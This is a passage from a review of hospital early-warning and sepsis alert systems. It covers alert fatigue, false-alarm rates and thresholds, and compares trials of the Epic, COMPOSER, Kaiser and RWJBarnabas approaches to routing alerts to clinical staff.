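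*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar result for skin lesions. AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not raise it further (p = 0.34). The explanations did increase trust and confidence, as the title indicates, but a clinician who gains confidence but not accuracy will also be more confident when wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent data that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in incorrect advice.

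Other research is more favourable to explanations, but it measures trust rather than accuracy. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found ten studies that discussed explanations and trust, many of which noted that doctors trusted a system more when it could provide explanations. Trust helps patients only when the advice is right. These findings are consistent with the imaging experiments, in which trust rose but accuracy did not change.

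Interviews about sepsis alerts also seem to conflict on whether clinicians need explanations. Weissman's interviewees wanted a clear explanation, while the TREWS users said understanding the system's logic in an individual case would not change their decision. None of the 20 TREWS users fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly thought the system checked measurements against fixed limits. They trusted TREWS because they had seen it work on their own patients, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they knew how the developers had tested it. They also had little time to explore the screens that ranked the factors behind a prediction.

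The disagreement over explanations shrinks once the term is defined. TREWS users did not need to know how the model combined its inputs, but the alert page listed the factors that had triggered the alert. Weissman's interviewees similarly wanted to know which vital signs had changed, in what direction and over what period. A nurse can check a rising pulse at the bedside in a minute but cannot check a weight inside a model, and a coloured patch on a scan is hardly easier for a surgeon to test. The imaging experiments therefore leave open whether a short list of changed measurements would help ward staff separate good alerts from bad ones. A hospital could test this by randomly including the list in some alerts. It could then compare, with and without the list, how often staff dismiss alerts for patients who turn out to be deteriorating and how often they treat patients who are not.

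## What causes alert fatigue, and what reduces it?

Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many that are false, repeated or irrelevant. Researchers usually infer it from behaviour, such as how many alerts clinicians dismiss and how quickly. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites what alert fatigue is like. As far as the researchers knew, all the alerts these doctors received were rule-based. The alerts included warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and reminders to prevent blood clots or record a resuscitation plan.

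### Desensitisation and overload

"Alert fatigue" covers two problems. One is desensitisation, where a doctor has seen an alert so often that she hardly registers it, and the other is overload, where she is still trying to read her alerts but has more to take in than she can manage.

The Australian doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all, especially a passive one, and one called alerts "part of the furniture". At other times they recognised an alert from its title or layout and closed it without reading the details. Many did not feel fatigued when they did this and considered it efficient. One said fatigue wasn't involved, because the alerts in the hospital's system were so ineffective that doctors didn't rely on them.

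Doctors felt overloaded, and were frustrated by alerts that were ambiguous or slow to resolve, such as allergy and drug-interaction warnings that looked alike. One doctor said that being interrupted while keeping six pieces of information in mind could mean forgetting two of them.

The difference between overload and desensitisation affects how a hospital should measure fatigue. A survey asking doctors whether alerts tire them will pick up overload but may miss desensitisation, which is more dangerous if it leads doctors to overlook something important. Dismissal rates can overstate fatigue, because a doctor may dismiss a familiar alert within a second after correctly deciding that it doesn't apply. Newton and colleagues recommend using both measures.

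Overloaded doctors can also become desensitised to alerts. Some found certain alerts so demanding that they eventually began closing them as soon as they appeared. The researchers think this habit may protect doctors from burnout, but it is hard to break. Some doctors started reading alerts again after making a mistake, then became complacent once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

Newton and colleagues found that all 20 doctors in their study had some alert fatigue, but none was fatigued by every alert. They therefore describe fatigue as a continuum, where a doctor's position depends on the alert, her own state and her workplace.

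Doctors objected to alerts that were irrelevant, repeated or badly timed, and to alerts that arrived together, up to ten in a single encounter. For example, a prompt to update a resuscitation plan appeared when a doctor had opened the chart for another reason. The number of alerts was rarely a problem by itself. Alerts that matched a doctor's responsibilities, such as those about discharge medicines, often caused no fatigue even when doctors frequently disregarded them.

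Doctors who saw alerts as a useful check reported less fatigue, while low mood and tiredness made it worse. The more experienced participants said they suffered less than they had as juniors because they now knew how to respond, although many participants assumed that senior doctors suffered more. Only five of the 20 participants were registrars, the most senior grade in the study, so this is weak evidence about seniority.

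Fatigue also rose on after-hours shifts, when doctors cover several wards, and at the start of shifts, when they don't yet know the patients. New doctors picked up habits from colleagues who complained about alerts and clicked past them. Doctors gave less priority to alerts sent to a whole team, since each could assume that someone else would respond. EHR alerts competed with pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, so removing some alerts could leave doctors almost as overloaded as before.

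Clinicians responded less promptly to TREWS alerts on units that had recently received many alerts, which fits this account, although those units were probably busier in other ways too.

### How repeats build up

A large share of alerts can be repeats. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) examines a rule-based sepsis alert in the children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. The alert fires when a child's vital signs reach a set score, and the bedside nurse must then answer seven questions. Repeats made up 486 of 895 alerts (54%) over three months in 2019–20, and 473 of 925 (51%) in the same months a year later.

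The alert's design caused some of these repeats. If the nurse clicks "I need more time", the alert returns after 20 minutes. If she hasn't completed the form within 15 minutes, the software notifies the charge nurse, who supervises the shift, and does so again every 15 minutes. So when a nurse is too busy to respond, both she and her supervisor get more alerts.

Most alerts did not lead to a finding of possible sepsis. Nurses' answers pointed to it on 40 of 503 completed forms in the first period and 12 of 532 in the second. The counts don't show whether this drop occurred because fewer children had sepsis in the second year or because nurses had got used to answering no. Routine care such as breathing treatments caused between 12% and 15% of the alerts. In one case, staff recorded a heart rate of 531 while a child was wearing a chest physiotherapy vest.

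The evidence in these two studies that repetition itself reduces attention comes from doctors' own accounts. One of the Australian doctors said people stop paying attention to an alert that has popped up 20 times in a day, whatever its colour. Sears and colleagues did not measure whether nurses paid less attention to the fifth alert than to the first.

### Why most alerts are false

Most AI alerts for sepsis and deterioration are false, largely because these events are rare. Newton and colleagues assume that AI alerts have a high positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) when they suggest that doctors might accept them automatically, which would be the opposite of alert fatigue.

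Suppose a model monitors 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom (2%) will deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 90%, so it also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 patients who will not deteriorate, which is 98 people. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the PPV is 14%. About six in seven alerts are false because patients who will not deteriorate outnumber those who will by 49 to 1.

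The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes. The third row is based on the assumption that raising the threshold to reach 95% specificity reduces sensitivity to 60%.

| 1,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Better model: 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
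| Same model, higher threshold: 60% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% |
| Starting model, but 10% of patients will deteriorate | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |

Raising specificity from 90% to 95% halves the false alarms. A better model can do this without missing more patients. Raising the alert threshold on the same model also halves false alarms, but in this example it doubles the number of missed patients.

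Real scores give similar results. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, a plan for a systematic review, cites a study of NEWS2 at its 5-point threshold. Sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 86%. Staff had to evaluate 8.2 patients (a PPV of about 12%) for each one who died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned admission to critical care within 24 hours.

In the Yale comparison of six scores, Edelson and colleagues found that a small difference in specificity had a large effect on PPV. At the lower thresholds, eCART and NEWS had similar sensitivity, but specificity was 97.2% for eCART and 94.5% for NEWS. That difference made eCART's PPV nearly twice as high.

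### The Epic Sepsis Model and its revision

A model can become much better at ranking patients without producing many fewer false alarms. Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case. University of Michigan researchers published a test of its first version in 2021, before the larger Michigan study of 77,000 patients. They used nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and left out scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened.

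University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model flagged almost 20 of every 100 patients admitted, and staff would have had to check all those flagged to find two or three with sepsis, or 12% of those flagged.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed weights, whereas the second is a set of boosted decision trees that each hospital trains on local data. The second version also uses an international consensus definition of sepsis.

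The updated sepsis model ranks patients better than the earlier version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found a ranking figure between 82% and 92%. But its PPV was still low, its alert burden was still high, and its performance varied widely between institutions. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts.

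*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows how much the measured alert burden depends on how predictions are counted. When results were counted by hospital stay, the second version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time, and 14.5% of those it flagged developed sepsis. That is close to the first version's 12%, although the hospitals and methods differed. When each prediction was counted separately, the ranking was correct 62% of the time, and about 4% of alerts were true, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

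Staff would see 24 false alerts for each true one only if every high score triggered a new alert. They see far fewer if the hospital silences repeat alerts. Whether a model produces a manageable number of alerts can therefore depend on how the hospital sets it up.

### What a higher threshold costs

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the threshold, but in the Yale data each score would then have missed more deteriorating patients. The table compares the lower and higher thresholds for four of the six scores. Its figures are calculated from the study's counts, which include 16,693 admissions with a deterioration. On the Rothman Index, a lower number means higher risk.

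| Score and change in threshold | Fewer admissions flagged | More deteriorations missed | Fewer flags per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 to 7 | 63,810 | 2,817 | 23 |
| eCART, 94 to 97 | 27,079 | 1,278 | 21 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 to 54 | 83,475 | 4,718 | 18 |
| Rothman Index, 41 to 24 | 47,251 | 3,878 | 12 |

Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 would have cut the number of flagged patients by more than half, but one more deterioration would have gone unflagged for every 23 flags avoided. Whether this is acceptable depends on what else would alert staff to the deteriorating patients who were not flagged. Staff would still have noticed some of them through a nurse's concern or a routine check.

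Switching to a better score reduces flags with far fewer extra misses. Moving from NEWS at a threshold of 5 to eCART at a threshold of 94 would have avoided about 630 flags for each extra miss. Edelson has a financial stake in this result through equity in AgileMD, and she and Churpek have a patent on eCART that pays royalties. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores ran live. An independent comparison with all the scores running live would be more convincing.

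By these counts, NEWS at 5 would have flagged an average of about ten new patients per campus per day across the seven campuses over the study period, and eCART at 94 about six. These figures are only a rough guide to daily workload because the campuses varied greatly in size and each admission is counted once, which leaves out repeat alerts. A nurse could probably check six patients a day without becoming fatigued, but not if each patient set off an alert every hour.

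### Silencing repeats

Silencing an alert after someone has checked the patient avoids the main drawback of a higher threshold, because staff still get the first warning. In the Michigan children's unit, the alert stops for six hours if the nurse's answers don't suggest sepsis, and for 48 hours if the team confirms it. Clinicians can also change the limits for a child whose vital signs they expect to be abnormal.

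During a fixed pause, as with Duke's pages, a patient can worsen while the alert is silent. One possible solution is to end the pause early if the estimated risk rises sharply. The hospital would then have to decide how large a rise ends the pause, which is another threshold with the same trade-off.

Clinicians often want alerts to stop once treatment has begun, as the Penn State trainees did, but these later alerts can still prompt staff to review a patient's plan. At the site of the Michigan survey, a positive screen leads to a short bedside meeting. Of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who replied, 32 said the meeting usually happened after the team had already recognised sepsis and started treatment, but 17 said it still led to changes in the patient's care. A hospital that silences alerts for every treated patient might therefore lose some of that benefit.

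### Restricting and ranking alerts

A hospital can also raise a model's PPV by running it only on patients who are already at higher risk. In the last row of the worked example, where 10% of patients will deteriorate instead of 2%, the same model has a PPV of 47%.

The Danish study comparing NEWS with machine learning supports this approach. Yesil reports a gain of 78.1 correct identifications per 10,000 patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, but only 0.9 among those with a NEWS of 0 to 4.

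At a 5% risk, one correct identification is worth 19 false alarms, so the gain in the high-risk group equals about 1,480 false alarms avoided per 10,000 patients. Across all patients, the published version of the study reports a gain of 1.9, which equals only 36 false alarms avoided per 10,000.

Yesil concludes that hospitals should use simple scores for low-risk patients and save complex models for high-risk ones. This would reduce alerts but give up much of the early warning, because the complex model would not help a patient with a NEWS of 2 who will collapse the next day. Patients with a NEWS of 7 already need an emergency assessment, so the model could help a busy team decide whom to see first but would rarely identify a patient they had overlooked.

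The Danish researchers also tested a shorter version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. *Complex models, marginal benefits* estimates that using this version would free about three minutes per patient encounter. Yesil reports that the shorter score lost 0.1 identifications per 10,000 among low-risk patients, but 60.2 among high-risk patients. Staff would therefore need to return to the full set of measurements as soon as they had doubts about a patient's condition.

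As a compromise, a tiered system can monitor every patient but send urgent alerts only for those at highest risk. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates*, tested a tiered system for predicting death in hospital on data from 174,292 emergency department visits in China and the United States. Adjusting the thresholds to prioritise high-risk patients raised the PPV from 9.8–18.8% to 32.5–40.5%, depending on the hospital.

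They also report that more than 98% of the patients rated low-risk survived. But more than 95% of all patients admitted from an emergency department typically survive their hospital stay, so a system that rated everyone low-risk would do almost as well on this measure. The higher PPV comes largely from stricter thresholds, which usually miss more patients. Tiers reduce the number of missed patients only if someone still looks at those below the top tier.

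### Pop-ups or icons: the Vanderbilt trial

A hospital could avoid interrupting clinicians by showing a patient's risk as an icon instead of a pop-up. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some neurological conditions raise the risk of suicide, but not all of the clinics screened every patient for it.

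When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data to estimate the patient's chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. Over six months, 596 of 7,732 encounters (8%) reached the alert threshold, an estimated risk of 2%. The EHR randomly assigned these encounters to one of two displays. In 289 of them, the clinician saw a pop-up and an icon in the patient's summary panel. In the other 307, the clinician saw only the icon, labelled "elevated suicide risk score", and could read the pop-up's message by hovering over it.

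The main outcome was whether the clinician used the alert to record a decision to assess the patient's suicide risk in person. The researchers also read the notes from every encounter to see whether the clinician had documented an assessment. For comparison, they searched the notes of patients with similar predicted risk who had attended the same clinics a year earlier.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Year before the trial |
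|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | No alert existed |
| Notes documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The odds of a decision to assess were about 18 times as high with the pop-up (95% confidence interval 6 to 49). The effect on documented assessments was smaller but still large. In the pop-up group, only 52% of decisions to assess led to a documented assessment. Some clinicians may have spoken to the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked the option just to clear the screen. The 22% rate of documented assessments is therefore a safer estimate of the pop-up's effect than the 42% rate of decisions to assess.

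Results with the icon were worse than in the year before, when there was no alert. Walsh and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were not just trying harder because they were in a trial. But the trial's design may also explain the result. It randomised encounters rather than clinicians, so the same clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. Some clinicians may have come to assume that a patient without a pop-up didn't need an assessment. If so, icons might work better in a clinic that never used pop-ups.

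The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented any harm, because the researchers found no suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days. Based on the model's average risk estimates, 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other, about 19 attempts would be expected among the 561 patients. Either the records missed attempts, for example because patients went to other hospitals, or the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics. Overestimates could worsen alert fatigue, because clinicians have little reason to keep reading alerts that never turn out to be right.

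It is harder to judge how much the pop-ups disrupt clinicians' work because the trial did not measure it. Hospitals would need about five or six pop-ups for each additional documented assessment. That seems worthwhile if a pop-up takes a few seconds, but not if it makes a clinician forget something more urgent or pay less attention to the next alert.

The pop-ups were also rare. The 71 clinicians in the trial received 289 in six months, or about four each. The response rate might fall considerably if clinicians received four a day. The result supports using pop-ups for infrequent alerts about something serious that clinicians would otherwise overlook. It also suggests that replacing pop-ups with icons can reduce interruptions but leave almost nobody acting on the alert.

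### Interruption in proportion to the danger

Clinicians accept interruption when the danger justifies it. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Fifteen were clinicians who receive pop-up alerts, and seven helped approve, design or maintain them. The interviews covered pop-ups in general, including those for drugs, allergies and sepsis.

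The clinicians would tolerate more false alarms from alerts about more serious dangers. They also thought these alerts should be harder to dismiss, even to the point of blocking other work, while minor alerts should not interrupt at all. They wanted alerts to take account of what they were doing, since a clinician busy writing admission orders is likely to click through a pop-up without reading it.

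Sepsis alerts show how hard it is to satisfy these wishes. The clinicians considered sepsis serious enough to justify false alarms, but they also named sepsis alerts as a typical example of unhelpful ones. One said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Unless the model improves, high sensitivity for a rare condition usually brings many false alarms. A hospital could keep the sensitive threshold for a passive list and use pop-ups only for the highest scores. The Vanderbilt result suggests that somebody would then have to be responsible for checking the list.

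Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research on drug-interaction alerts, which are rule-based. In that research, clinicians accepted more of the severe and moderate warnings after a hospital sorted them into tiers by severity. Most of the Brigham's alerts came bundled from outside vendors and were not ranked by severity.

The staff who manage the alerts said there are so many because, after a safety incident or a new regulation, adding a pop-up is easier and cheaper than changing how people work. For example, the hospital used pop-ups to make clinicians complete their checks of patients' medication lists, when it could have hired and trained pharmacy technicians to help. Safety leaders also worried more about a missing alert than about too many, partly because they didn't trust clinicians to act without a prompt.

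Existing pop-ups are hard to remove. Each month, the hospital's information systems team reviews alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. It takes some of them back to the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to give them up. The hospital retires zero to two pop-ups a month out of thousands.

Clinicians also wanted alerts that changed care and improved patients' outcomes, whereas the administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. By the administration's standard, an alert can succeed even if every clinician ignores it. To reduce fatigue, a hospital therefore needs to change how it approves and reviews alerts, as well as the alerts themselves. For example, it could give each new pop-up an expiry date, so that the committee that wanted it would have to justify keeping it.

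Clinicians suggested batching non-urgent alerts to deal with when they had time. This would leave fewer pop-ups to distract them from deterioration alerts, which are unsuitable for batching because they may be useless a few hours later.

The interviews are better evidence of how fatigue arises than of how common these views are. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians and only four agreed to take part, so they found the other 11 through participants' suggestions. People with strong opinions about pop-ups were probably more likely to volunteer.

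### Letting a language model read the notes

Many false alarms happen because the software has an abnormal measurement but not the explanation for it, which may be in the doctor's notes. One of the Brigham clinicians wanted a large language model to interpret alerts in the context of the whole chart. COMPOSER-LLM, a new version of the San Diego sepsis model COMPOSER, uses a language model to read the clinical notes and refine the prediction when the original model is uncertain.

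*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the two versions at two emergency departments. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts from the original model, used from December 2022 to July 2024, and to 18% to 22% of alerts from the new version, used from August 2024 to March 2025. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

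The departments used one version after the other, so anything else that changed in August 2024 could have affected the result. The researchers used the earlier data to predict what would have happened without the new version, adjusting for season, patients' other illnesses and the number of visits. This prediction can't account for unmeasured changes, such as new staff, extra training, or clinicians getting used to the alert. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the two versions over the same months would avoid this problem.

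A lower share of rejected alerts also doesn't necessarily mean fewer interruptions. The abstract lists 2,539 alerts over 20 months with the original model (about 127 a month) and 1,978 over eight months with the new one (about 247 a month). If the counts are comparable, clinicians answered "no infection suspected" about 35 times a month before the change and about 50 times after. Unless a rise in patient numbers or a difference in how the researchers counted alerts explains the increase, clinicians received more unwanted alerts with the new version.

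Wu and colleagues tested a similar filter in their tiered system. A language model reviewed the factors behind each patient's risk estimate and screened out alerts that made little clinical sense, which raised the PPV by 11.5% in data from outside the development hospitals. Any such filter could remove a correct alert, for example if a doctor's note confidently gives the wrong explanation for a fast pulse. The COMPOSER-LLM results can't show how often this happens because they leave out patients with sepsis whom the new version failed to flag.

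## Who in a hospital should receive the alert?

A hospital can send an alert to the bedside nurse, the treating physician, or both, to a remote nurse who checks it first, or straight to the rapid response team. Staff near the patient can check an alert fastest, but they face the most interruptions, and a nurse usually cannot order antibiotics or a scan. Staff further away may have more time or more authority, but they know less about the patient.

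If the person who sees the alert cannot change the treatment, someone has to pass the alert on, and each handover can cause a delay. The table shows where these handovers occur.

| Route | Who sees the alert first | Who decides whether it matters | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | The patient's nurse | The nurse | The nurse tells a physician, who orders treatment |
| Treating physician | The physician | The physician | The physician orders treatment and the nurse gives it |
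| Nurse and physician together | Both | Both, in a short meeting | Whichever of them the task belongs to |
| Remote nurse | A nurse away from the ward | The remote nurse, then a response-team nurse at the bedside | The response-team nurse calls the physician, who orders treatment |
| Rapid response team | The team member on duty | The team | The team, together with the ward's own staff |

### The bedside nurse: COMPOSER in San Diego

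*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, sent nurses alerts from the sepsis model COMPOSER. Every hour, the software estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If the risk is above the threshold, a pop-up showing the main reasons for the estimate appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately, which she can do from inside the alert.

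The hospital chose nurses to receive the alert because it pops up only in an open chart, and nurses open charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might not open the right chart soon enough. Nurses could also spare physicians some unnecessary alerts.

Nurses said they would notify a physician in about 55% of cases and left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered. The light workload probably helped, since the departments had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

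Nurses passed on about 129 of COMPOSER's 235 monthly alerts, so physicians received 45% fewer than if every alert had gone to them. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, 20% of the alerts were correct. If that held in live use, only about 47 of the 235 were correct, and most of the alerts that reached physicians were still false.

In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% in the nearly two years before. Boussina and colleagues used the same kind of prediction as the COMPOSER-LLM study to calculate that 11.4% would have died without the alert. They therefore estimate that the alert reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths among 1,152 patients.

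More than half of that estimate comes from a predicted rise in deaths rather than from the fall the hospitals observed. A rise is plausible because the alert went live in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But if the prediction was too high, the estimated benefit is also too high.

It is also unclear whether the nurses' messages saved the lives. Antibiotics came sooner when a nurse said she would notify a physician. For an 80-year-old man with typical illness scores, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave that answer and 14.5 hours if she answered "no infection suspected". But nurses would naturally notify physicians about the patients who looked most ill. And when the nurse replied that treatment was already under way, she had little to pass on, yet the time was shorter than for unanswered alerts by almost as much as when she said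 she would notify a physician.

The weakness of this route is that it depends on one nurse's judgment and her ability to reach a physician. If she wrongly answers that she suspects no infection, the alert stays silent for eight hours. Even when she is right to worry, she has to persuade a busy doctor, though the English interviews suggest that the alert can help with that.

### The treating physician

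Alerting the physician removes a handover, because the person who sees the alert can order the treatment. TREWS worked this way.

A small randomised trial suggests that alerting the treating clinicians can speed up care. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes 598 patients at one emergency department in 2019. Clinicians treating 285 of them received warnings from Epic's sepsis model, while the software silenced the warnings for the other 313. Boussina and colleagues report that patients in the alert group had more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days, though this result comes from a single centre. The trial had no group in which only nurses received the warning, so it cannot show that physicians are better recipients.

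A page can reach a physician who would miss a pop-up because she doesn't have the chart open. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a randomised trial of paging clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing the three-hour limit for guideline treatment. The pages increased both orders for this treatment and its delivery. They reminded clinicians of a specific task that was running late, which is easier to act on than a prediction of an illness that nobody had noticed. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died. Many patients had their antibiotics stopped early or had no bacteria in any culture, so some of the extra treatment may have been unnecessary.

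Physicians are also the hardest staff to match to a patient at a given hour. At night, one doctor may cover several wards and may never have met the patient. An alert sent to the doctor named in the chart may reach someone who has gone home. The hospital therefore needs an accurate, continuously updated list of which doctor is covering each patient, and the alert software has to use it.

### Nurse and physician together: the Stanford huddle

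The nurse knows how the patient looks now, and the physician knows the treatment plan and can change it. Sending the alert to both gives them the same information, but each may assume that the other will deal with it, as the Australian junior doctors did with team alerts. To address this, Stanford linked the alert to a huddle, a short conversation between the nurse and physician about the patient.

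The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medicine units. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, according to *The Hospitalist*. When a score reached the threshold, an alert prompted the huddle. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022.

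The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Comparing all patients who had a huddle with all those who did not would be misleading, because the patients who trigger the alert are the sickest. If the threshold were 60, a patient who scored 61 would be hardly more ill than one who scored 59, but only the first would get a huddle. The risk of a bad outcome should rise smoothly with the score, so if it suddenly drops at 60, the huddle is the most likely explanation.

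The method would fail if staff could push patients over the cutoff, or if the hospital used the same cutoff to start some other treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, lists the checks the researchers reported. They looked for an unusual number of patients on one side of the cutoff and for sudden differences in patients' characteristics. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and varied how close to the cutoff a patient had to be to be included.

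Among the 963 patients near the threshold in the main analysis, the huddle programme lowered the risk of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the true effect could be very small or very large. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. A patient whose score is far above it may already be too ill for a conversation to help.

In this study, an escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Staff choose whether to call the team, and a nurse may see no need to if the huddle has already brought a physician to the bedside. Some of the fall in escalations could therefore reflect a change in who treated the patient rather than in how ill the patient became.

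The huddle requires two people to be free at the same time. On a medical unit, this is easier at 11 am than at 3 am, when the physician may be admitting a patient on another floor.

### A remote nurse who checks first: Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals routed the model's alerts through a nurse before they reached the ward. In a two-hospital pilot, clinicians could see the scores on dashboards that refreshed every six hours. For the wider programme, Kaiser stopped showing the scores to hospital staff to avoid alert fatigue. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps that replaced the dashboards.

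Every hour, the software, Advance Alert Monitor, estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the estimate reaches 8%, it alerts a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reviews the chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. The response nurse assesses the patient and calls the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue plan (which may include a transfer to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse then follows the case to check that the hospital follows the programme's standards.

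The route has more handovers than any other, but it has fixed roles. The response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients, so they don't have to leave one patient to assess another. The alerts also give 12 hours' warning, so a few minutes of chart review use up little of the time available.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. This let researchers compare patients the programme flagged with patients it would have flagged at hospitals that did not yet have it, including in the year before the programme began. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

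Attending to flagged patients could leave staff with less time for others on the ward, so the researchers also looked at patients who never triggered an alert. Their adjusted relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), which gives no sign of harm.

It is still unclear how the programme reduced deaths. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes to patients' resuscitation instructions. They could not identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture explained the result. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because only the first three hospitals were sequenced at random and practical and geographic considerations decided the order of the rest.

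The screening nurse can filter out alerts that the chart already explains, but she can't see the patient. A confused patient who has pulled off his oxygen and a patient whose lungs are failing may have similar numbers on her screen. The model's sensitivity at this threshold is 49%, so ward staff still have to notice about half of the deteriorating patients without an alert.

Ward nurses may resent instructions from someone they have never met. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. While she is going to check one patient, a remote nurse "whose name and location she never knows" tells her to check another who is at risk of falling. Kaiser's design avoids part of this problem because the remote nurse contacts a response nurse who is free to go,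 not the nurse with a full list of patients. If a hospital's remote nurse messages bedside nurses directly, they are still interrupted, even though someone else screens the alerts.

### Paging the response team: RWJBarnabas

The response team can also receive the alert directly, without anyone screening it first. This removes the reliance on bedside staff to call the team, which *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients on clinical outcomes* identifies as the weak point even at hospitals that already have one. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* adds that automatic activation might save the time staff spend on phone calls. Both papers concern systems that use early warning scores or vital signs rather than machine learning.

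RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, sent its Epic Deterioration Index alerts to a response team. A committee chose the team over the attending physician or bedside nurse to limit administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. RWJBarnabas began piloting the alert at its main hospital in May 2023, tried it at three more hospitals with differently staffed teams, and extended it to all its hospitals in March 2024.

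Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and higher scores are red. A red score triggers a text message to the team with the main reason for the alert. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* describes the team as a nurse with either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. The team can therefore examine the patient and order treatment in one visit. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the software holds back the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

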